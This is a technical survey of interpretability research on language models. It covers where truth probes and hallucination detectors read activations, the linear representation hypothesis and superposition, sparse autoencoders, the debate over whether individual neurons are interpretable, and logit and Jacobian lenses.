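A trained network can rebuild whole sentences from the vector at a full stop, even though context tokens don't seem to store a name for Qwen3 to copy. The network learned to extract whatever the vector contained, whereas Qwen3 had to answer with its existing layers. The name could be present at the full stop in a form that those layers don't use for copying. By contrast, deleting sentiment at commas did change the models' answers.

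One position can therefore hold several facts, and the same fact can be readable at several positions, which complicates the search for human concepts inside models. Researchers often label a direction by looking at the words around the places where it is most active. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that this method can produce the wrong label when the direction represents information about an earlier entity. A direction for "the previous character was tall" would be most active in sentences about somebody else, who might well be short.

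## Which position to read when testing whether a model takes a statement as true

A *truth probe* tries to read from a model's activations whether the model takes a statement to be true, without relying on the answer it gives when asked. The probe takes a single vector as input, but a sentence such as "Boston is in the US." fills about six positions, each with its own vector in every layer. Whoever builds the probe therefore has to choose one position or combine several.

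### How a truth probe works

Researchers train a truth probe like any other probe, using statements that they have labelled true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical design. They subtract the average vector $\mu$ from each statement's vector $h$ and train the weights $w$ in

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big),$$

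where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ is the *truth direction*. The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Researchers use the same method to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's own answers. In this case, they label each answer by whether it was right.

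For "Boston is in the US.", the options look like this:

| Where the probe reads | What the column can contain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | "Boston is in the" | The text has not claimed anything yet |
| "US" | The whole claim | Someone has to find the word that completes the claim |
| The full stop | The claim, and that the sentence is over | The model may not have carried the signal this far |
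| The last token of a longer text | The claim and everything after it | Later text can blur the signal |
| An average of all six | A mixture | Four of the six vectors come before "US" |

Most researchers read the last token because it is the only one that can attend to the entire text. In a standalone sentence such as "Boston is in the US.", that token is the full stop, and models seem to gather information at punctuation marks. Reading at "US" instead is risky because the vector there would be the same if the sentence were "Boston is in the US state of Ohio", which is false.

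### Confident verdicts on unfinished sentences

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the habit of reading the last token because it assumes that a signal that arises at an earlier token such as "US" will remain intact until the full stop. They think it makes more sense to probe where the claim is completed.

A simple probe on layer 13 of Llama 3 8B illustrates the problem. Its direction is the average last-token vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. When applied to every token, the probe gave confident scores on words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence had made any claim. In one example, a false statement was followed by more text that ended in a question mark. The probe's score was 0.39 at the statement's full stop, which correctly counts as false, but 0.95 at the question mark, which counts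 as true. The probe also gave confident scores on some words in a sentence that made no factual claim.

The probe's score at the word "the" doesn't show that the model has classified a statement as true or false. The formula returns a number for any vector, and this probe wasn't trained on any from the middle of a sentence. Choosing which position to read is still a practical problem, though, because ordinary text doesn't mark where claims end.

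Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative, sAwMIL, learns which tokens to read. It treats a statement as a bag of vectors and assumes that a true statement contains at least one vector that carries a signal of truth, while other statements contain none. Training has three stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole bags. Words like "The city of Riga is in" also occur in false statements, so they can't help it much.
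2. Score every token in the true statements and keep only the highest-scoring ones as examples of the signal.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier to separate those tokens from all the others.

They train one such probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither". The "neither" examples are statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then combine the three into a single probe that can abstain when its confidence is low.

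In 46 of 48 comparisons across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, sAwMIL beat a similar three-way classifier trained on last tokens. However, both probes had to score every token, which put the last-token classifier at a disadvantage. When both read only the last token, they performed about equally well. The last-token classifier still transferred less well to new subjects, so training on more positions seems to help in some way besides locating the claim.

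In the example sentences, sAwMIL gave no signal until the claim was complete. This is partly due to its training, because the second stage uses the known structure of the sentences and takes examples only from the ending ("Latvia"). sAwMIL also transferred unevenly across topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on city locations scored 0.96 on new city statements but only 0.62 on statements about medicines.

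### Reading the answer itself

Research on hallucinations had already moved away from reading the last token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in particular tokens, and that probes work best on the *exact answer tokens*. If a model is asked for South Carolina's capital and replies "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the exact answer is "Columbia". But the probes did not generalise well from one dataset to another.

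A second language model can find these tokens without knowing whether the answer is right, but running it takes extra computation. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used GPT-4o for this, and a manual check found that it had picked out the answer correctly in 96.6% of cases. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, therefore overstate the problem when they object that finding the tokens requires the correct answer, which a hallucination detector doesn't have.

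Wang and colleagues propose reading at the end of the first sentence the model writes, because models usually answer early. A simple rule finds the first full stop, ignoring those in abbreviations, decimals and similar cases. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, this raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral 7B. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence anyway, whereas Llama often continued to the 30-token limit, repeating itself or going off topic.

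Much of the gain comes from discarding the rambling, regardless of what the detector reads. For Llama, the same cut raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 for a method that only measures overlap in wording. The rule can also select an answer that the model later retracts. For example, when asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes".

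Even the exact answer can span several tokens, some more informative than others. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied passages in which annotators had marked every hallucinated token. The model's uncertainty about the next token identified the first token of a hallucinated stretch with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but later tokens with only slightly more than 0.5. Once a model has written half of a wrong name, the other half is easy to predict. This signal comes from output probabilities, so probes on internal vectors may behave differently, especially because a multi-token name is complete only at its last token.

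*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) describes a method that, like sAwMIL, learns which tokens to read while training the detector. It selects the tokens that most strongly indicate a hallucination in wrong answers and the tokens that look most like hallucinations in correct answers, so that the detector learns from difficult cases.

### Two full stops with different roles

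Poulis and colleagues tested whether the text around a statement changes the truth direction. In one version, the model received only the statement. In another, the statement came between the question "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They always probed the last token, which was a full stop in the first version and a colon in the second. For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular in Llama 3.1 8B.

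The type of punctuation could have been responsible, so they ran several controls:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Truth direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Very different |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Very different |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Similar |
| An irrelevant sentence or "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Different, but less so |

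Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. In the third row, where the prompt had the question but no "Answer", the probe read the statement's own full stop again, and the direction was close to the original one. The question alone is therefore not enough to cause the shift, which suggests that the position matters too.

A plausible explanation is that the direction depends on what the model has to produce next. After the full stop in "Answer." it has to give a verdict, while after the full stop that ends the statement it could continue with almost anything. If so, position would matter a great deal even though the choice of punctuation mark doesn't.

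The question itself improves transfer when "Answer:" follows the statement. With both in place, a probe trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, but it transferred poorly without them. Prefixes that contained no question did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on other tasks, so which probes benefit varies between model families.

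### Two sources of the signal

A probe at a single position can also draw on different kinds of evidence for different answers. Luo and colleagues tested this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They stopped later positions from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. They called the signal question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it didn't.

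This definition guarantees some difference between the groups, so two further experiments are more informative. The first replaced the question's key words with those from another question, which should make a correct answer wrong. Question-anchored verdicts changed much more often than answer-anchored ones. The second gave the model only its own answer, without the question. Question-anchored verdicts again shifted substantially, while answer-anchored ones barely changed.

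The split is related to what the model has learned. Answers with question-anchored verdicts were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has the relevant knowledge, and otherwise on patterns in the answer itself. An answer-anchored probe may therefore detect what wrong answers typically look like rather than check the answer against a fact.

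The evidence for the answer-anchored source is weaker. In the first two experiments, probing the token just before the exact answer gave the same trends. In "It is Columbia", that token is "is", and its column can't contain "Columbia", so an unchanged verdict there can't depend on the answer. It may mean that the probe had little information and defaulted to the more common label, which would also fit the lower accuracy on obscure subjects.

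The distinction is still useful in practice. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and weighted the two by a third probe's estimate of which group an answer belonged to. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.75 on another.

### When accuracy decides the position

When a truth probe is accurate at a given position and layer, something there separates true statements from false ones for that kind of statement and prompt, but it may not be truth. From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward, Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that only registered whether a city and a country belong together would make this error, because it would give "Paris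 is not in France" a high score. Accuracy on the original statements did not reveal the problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

Choosing the most accurate position also inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose someone trains 160 probes, one at each of five positions in 32 layers, and tests them on 200 statements. If every probe had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best one would typically score 78% or 79% by luck. Real probes make similar errors, which reduces the inflation. Testing the chosen probe on new statements removes it.

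Even with fresh statements, the labels record what is true, not what the model takes as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label it false, but the model may have learned nothing about Bissau, or something wrong. A probe that perfectly detected what the model takes as true would disagree with the label whenever the model was mistaken. Selecting positions by accuracy therefore favours those where the probe can predict correctness, perhaps from cues such as how obscure the subject is, over those that reveal what the model takes as true.

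Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the model uses the truth directions that probes find. They added or subtracted a direction at the last token before the ending, for example at "in", and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on random tokens. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's direction and 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. A more elaborate probe trained only on last tokens reached 0.41, so a probe that reads the last token can still find a direction that affects the output. But the scale doesn't reflect whether the effect went the expected way. Random tokens are also an easy comparison, because a direction that favoured any sensible country name over them could score well without having anything to do with truth.

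Statements that the model itself gets wrong would make a better test. On these, a probe should match the model's answers if it detects the model's view, and the labels if it detects correctness. However, a model's answer might not match its internal view. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes and answers disagreed, and the probes were often better calibrated than the answers when the model was uncertain.

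## Directions and neurons as candidates for concepts

A truth probe measures a single direction, on the assumption that truth corresponds to one. Many researchers assume that concepts in general correspond to directions. If so, whenever "capital city" comes up in any text, the model's vector should have a component along the same direction. The main alternative is the neuron, which is part of the model whether or not anyone trains a probe.

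### Three claims in one hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents its features as directions. In its full form, the hypothesis describes the residual-stream vector $h(x)$ for an input $x$ as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i c_i(x)\, f_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot h(x).$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $c_i(x)$ is its strength, for instance how strongly the text concerns capital cities. The formula contains three separate claims:

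1. A feature is a single number, $c_i(x)$.
2. Projecting the vector onto the feature's direction recovers that number.
3. The directions, each multiplied by its number, add up to the whole vector.

The claim about adding up doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a model represents a thousand people using fifty attributes, such as "German" and "politician", whose directions are perpendicular. Each person's vector is a weighted sum of all fifty directions, with weights of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. The vectors of two different people are usually close to perpendicular. One part of the model can look up facts about Angela Merkel by projecting onto her direction, which gives 1 for her and nearly 0 for most other people. Another part can raise the scores of German words by projecting onto "German". Both "Angela Merkel" and "German" are therefore features that a projection recovers as single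 numbers.

When the text is about Merkel, her direction with a strength of 1 accounts for the whole vector $h$, and so do the fifty attributes with their own strengths. Adding up all 1,050 features therefore gives $2h$. Halving every strength would fix the total, but "Merkel" would then have a strength of 0.5, which is not the number the lookup reads.

Different parts of a model can work with different sets of features, and no single list has to suit them all. If the features are attributes and "Merkel" is only a bundle of them, the lookup of her mother tongue becomes a rule about fifty attributes at once. Treating people as the features instead turns the part that makes German words more likely into a rule about hundreds of people.

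The transformer's design doesn't guarantee any of the three claims either. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the whole process isn't linear, even though every block adds its output to the residual stream. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ after layer 10, the vector after layer 20 does not simply change by $v$, because the blocks in between receive different inputs. Suppose a later neuron's activation is $\max(0, s-2)$, where $s$ starts at 0 and adding $v$ raises it by 1. Adding $v$ or $2v$ leaves the activation at 0, while adding $3v$ raises it to 1.

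According to the note, a network without residual connections is also a sum of block outputs in this trivial sense, with a weight of one for the latest block and zero for the rest. Probes and added vectors often work anyway, but this is a finding about trained networks, and researchers have to check it for each concept.

### More features than dimensions

A residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a person can name far more concepts than that. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the vector could represent at most 4,096 features. *Superposition* is the proposal that models represent more features than this by giving them directions that are only roughly perpendicular.

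Three features A, B and C can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows what projection recovers when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Vector | Projections onto A, B, C | With negative values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
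| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature active alone is recovered exactly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active in 1% of inputs, two or more are active in only about 1% of the inputs where any is. Features interfere less in larger spaces, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 here.

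If the two numbers in the example are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron is involved in all three features. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. For example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Both neurons still respond to both features because the features don't line up with the neurons.

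### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores its features in superposition, reading its neurons one at a time won't reveal them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover them. It converts a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

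The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few strengths are above zero for any input. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training needs no labels, and people or other models name each feature afterwards, based on the text where it is most active.

The method has found many features that people can recognise, including abstract ones that respond to the same idea in several languages. But it assumes all three claims of the linear representation hypothesis, and it rebuilds the vectors imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model's predictions become when its activations at a single layer are replaced with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. They usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a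 hundredth, of the computing power, so the features evidently did not capture everything the model used. In a reply, Neel Nanda found the estimate plausible but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to get right.

In *feature splitting*, a sparse autoencoder represents one concept with several features. A small autoencoder might learn one feature for cities, while a larger one trained on the same model learns separate features for European and Asian cities. Because the number of features depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose, it can't be used to count the model's concepts.

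In *feature absorption*, a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active. The penalty on active features can cause this. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "city" and "Paris". A sparse autoencoder that keeps them separate needs a strength of 1 for each, for a total penalty of 2. It can rebuild the same vector with one feature that points halfway between them, at a strength and penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "Paris" feature that includes being a city, plus a "city" feature that is active for most cities but not for Paris.

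Anyone who named the second feature from its strongest examples would call it "city" and might never notice the gap. But projecting the original vector onto the model's own "city" direction still gives 1, so the gap comes from the sparse autoencoder, and the model may have an ordinary concept of a city.

### Counting characters on a curve

The helical curves for predicting line breaks, mentioned earlier, are a good test of these ideas because everyone can agree on what the model should track. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Because tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, the model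 has to estimate the line width, the characters used so far and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When the team averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variation between them. The probe's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence for a single "character count" direction. The probe works because the curve rises along one direction as the count increases, like a spiral staircase, while also turning in other dimensions.

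The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the team replaced the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed to match. Deleting those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

Representing two quantities on a curve makes it possible to compare them. Attention heads compare vectors by multiplying them. If a line's character count and width were plain numbers, a count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 30 and a width of 100 would give 3,000, even though the first line is nearly full and the second is not. If both quantities are instead placed on a circle, with two degrees for each character, the product of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. This is cos 16° = 0.96 with 8 characters left and cos 140°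 = −0.77 with 70 left, so it depends only on the remaining space.

The real heads work on the more complicated curve and also rotate it slightly, so that the match is best just before the end of the line. Several heads use different rotations. One of them alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together they cover the whole range.

The team also described the same curve with ten features from a dictionary of 10 million, trained by a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. Each feature was active over its own range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a more precise position. Dictionaries of different sizes found similar ranges, which is reassuring, but there was some splitting. Three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, with one active at all line widths, another mostly in wide text and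 a third mostly near the end of the line.

The dictionary therefore splits what a person would call one quantity into ten or more features, each with its own connections to other features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The description may be true, but it is more complicated than necessary.

The researchers' first attempt, without the dictionary, failed. They had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had also looked for straight lines, and hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at line breaks. The dictionary features helped them work out what to look for, but reading the examples that activated the features most strongly wasn't enough to explain them. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences between them became clear only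 on artificial text with known line widths.

Even here, the model's quantity differs slightly from the human one. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which in records of code changes can mark where to start counting. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without making the line longer, the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

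The team could draw the curve because they knew which number to sort the vectors by, but a concept like "dishonest" has no such number. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) look for concepts of any shape by grouping tokens whose vectors lie close together. In the typical layer they examined, only about 45% of tokens belonged to any group. When a language model labelled the groups in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, about half were grammatical, with no particular meaning in common. The researchers used the groups to compare models and didn't test whether the models use them, so we still don't know how many concepts have a shape like the character count's.

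### The old case against neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because nobody has to choose how many there are. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$ and uses the result to scale a fixed vector $w$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w.$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first reading acts as a gate. The second reading determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts $w$.

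*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons why researchers moved away from neurons, then disputes them. Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text. Representations appear to change from layer to layer, so a neuron in layer 5 might not be comparable with one in layer 20. Facts also seem to depend on many neurons at once, as the Google DeepMind team found when it tried to explain how a model looks up athletes' sports.

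Early measurements found most neurons hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model for how well they could be interpreted. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Goodfire's reply

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who had started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Much of the early support for the idea of superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the model's architecture but not its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.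 He concluded that the confusing neurons appeared because the original architecture caused the deep layers to train badly.

For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture developed from a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

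Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. The "iy" neuron shows how much these choices matter for the comparison with human concepts. Its history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but nobody would list the two as examples of the same concept. Everything a neuron responds to can have an understandable explanation without matching any category that people use.

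The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer measurements of a single mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

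They also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

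The 73% result is the most impressive of these because it depends on what the model does with the neuron. Telling activating text from random text is much easier. A description that only mentioned "American geography" might separate text that activates a Colorado neuron from random text almost perfectly, and would fail only on passages about other states, such as Utah. The results also concern strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence.

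### How many neurons it takes

Neurons with one clear function are of limited help if every prediction involves a huge number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families that don't use mixture-of-experts, though the smallest increase was only by a factor of 1.4.

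The post also questions Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which left out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the reported 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) finds that a few dozen components account for most of a prediction, which seems to conflict with counts in the hundreds of thousands. A component here is a neuron or one channel of an attention head. In a small model of the GPT-2 design, 53 components accounted for 90% of a typical prediction. The model still produced the same token when only eight components were kept at the final position and every other component there was set to zero. Eight random components failed to produce it in all 115 attempts. In twelve models from other developers, with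 up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough.

Oskin requires only that the top token stays the same at one position, and leaves earlier positions intact, whereas inneratom-ai requires the model to keep nearly all its accuracy, including the probabilities of less likely tokens, with neurons removed at every position. Oskin also lets contributions cancel. If one component adds 9 to a token's score, another adds 1 and a third subtracts 8, the token gains only 2, and the first component alone more than covers that. Counts that ignore the signs are in the thousands or higher. A short list of neurons can therefore explain why a model chose one word, but a full account of its behaviour still needs a very long list.

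### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the evidence against neurons came from the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They translated a neuron's vector $w$ into words using the Jacobian lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

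Their opening example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active on questions about a well-known password-cracking program and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", as the program is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by those inputs, and an automatic description based on the activating text had not mentioned the name.

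The example shows that the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture, but it doesn't establish that the neuron stands for a concept. The two Johns have only their name in common, and the neuron promotes an entry in the token vocabulary. A person might call this neuron "say John", which clearly describes what it does but is a poor example of a concept. Also, the 1% figure counts cases, while Cammarata's 90% counts neuron poles, so the two can't be compared directly.

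Shone and Dunlap address the other two objections. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The athletes study had looked for neurons that hold all of the model's information about one person. Shone and Dunlap's result is more hopeful, because a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable if each contributes a recognisable part.

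*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are of practical use. Neurons chosen for their outputs and the text that activates them detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The comparison with classifiers suggests that a concept such as "harmful" extends beyond any one neuron, as one would expect, because people chose the labels and the classifiers were trained to match them.

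A model can have readable neurons and still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, partly because compression in both places would create too much interference. The number of neurons relative to the size of the stream makes this plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all, and they write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular.

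### Tokens in single units, broader concepts in many

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) provides evidence from models built to be readable. He replaced ordinary neurons with units that combine two readings, $A$ and $B$, each between 0 and 1. A unit outputs either $A \times B$, which is high when both readings are high, or $A \times (1-B)$, which is high when only $A$ is high. Extra terms in the training loss pushed the readings towards 0 or 1 while ensuring they still varied with the input. The models had 125 million parameters and predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of that size.

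In the most readable version, 78% of the readings in these units were decisive and varied with the context. But only 39% had outputs that matched a nameable group of vocabulary entries. Fitting a correction to each layer raised this to 65%. It was much easier to show that a unit detected something definite than to identify what it detected.

Oskin then compared how well the best single unit in a late layer and the best weighted combination of that layer's $A \times B$ units detect five properties of tokens. The scores are AUROCs, as for the truth probes.

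| Property | Best single unit | All units combined |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

A single unit does nearly as well as the whole layer for these properties, and sometimes better. (The combination can score lower because it is fitted on one set of text and tested on another.)

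Other computations were spread across many units. To measure this, Oskin removed the joint output of a layer's $A \times B$ units and restored it a few directions at a time. Four directions recovered 95% of the lost performance in the first layer, but two of the last layers required about 256. The clearest spread-out feature responded to the boundaries of clauses and sentences, including words such as "But" and "If". It involved 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

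From this, Oskin concludes that single units represent token-like features, while abstract concepts are spread over many units. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. He chose the five token properties in advance, but he found the clause-boundary feature by examining directions that no single unit could reproduce, so it was bound to be spread out. That feature also concerns grammar, unlike concepts such as "capital city" or "dishonest". The models are small, and he trained only one of each kind.

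Another of his experiments suggests that the number of units behind a concept depends partly on training, not only on the concept. When he added a penalty to the training objective for units that are active at the same time, a concept that had involved 562 units could be edited at a single one, with no loss in quality.

### What would decide between the views

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define success differently. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues start from a neuron and look for a description that fits it, while Oskin, in the table, starts from a category and looks for a unit that fits it. Both searches could succeed and still give different answers. Every neuron might have a short, accurate description even if no single neuron corresponds to "dishonest".

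A decisive test would fix a list of concepts before anyone looked inside the model. The list should include token-like properties such as capital letters, ordinary categories such as capital cities, and abstract concepts such as dishonesty. For each concept, researchers would compare the best single neuron, the best group of ten or a hundred neurons, the best sparse-autoencoder feature and the best direction from a probe, all in the same large model. The text would have to include near misses, such as Sydney, New York and other famous cities that aren't capitals, because almost any candidate can tell capital cities from random text.

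The next step would be to test whether the model uses each candidate. If changing one neuron alters what the model writes about capitals as much as changing the best direction does, with no more side effects, the neuron would be the better candidate because it requires no second network and no labels. If the direction does clearly better, and its lead grows as the concepts get more abstract, Oskin's division between tokens and broader concepts would hold in models that people use. If both do badly on a concept that the model plainly handles well, it would be worth looking for a curve like the one for character counts.

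The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of unit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research was to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary web text may fail in those situations. A more direct check of Goodfire's 90% figure may come soon from a labelling study that inneratom-ai has announced.

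## Describing activations with words from the token vocabulary

Researchers usually name neurons and sparse-autoencoder features based on the text that activates them. A *lens* instead labels activations with tokens from the model's vocabulary. After the final layer, the model converts a vector into a score for every token. A lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer, and researchers read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of that vector.

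### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest version, the *logit lens*, applies the matrix $W_U$, which the model normally applies to its final vector, directly to the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$. This works fairly well in late layers, where the remaining blocks change the vector little. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, and in early layers the top tokens are mostly noise.

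Gurnee and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper introduced the Jacobian lens, show the problem with a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then answer "red". (They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, regardless of how many the model has.) The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". An earlier correction, the *tuned lens*, fits a linear map at each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction. It gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, mostly displacing the intermediate answer, "Mars".

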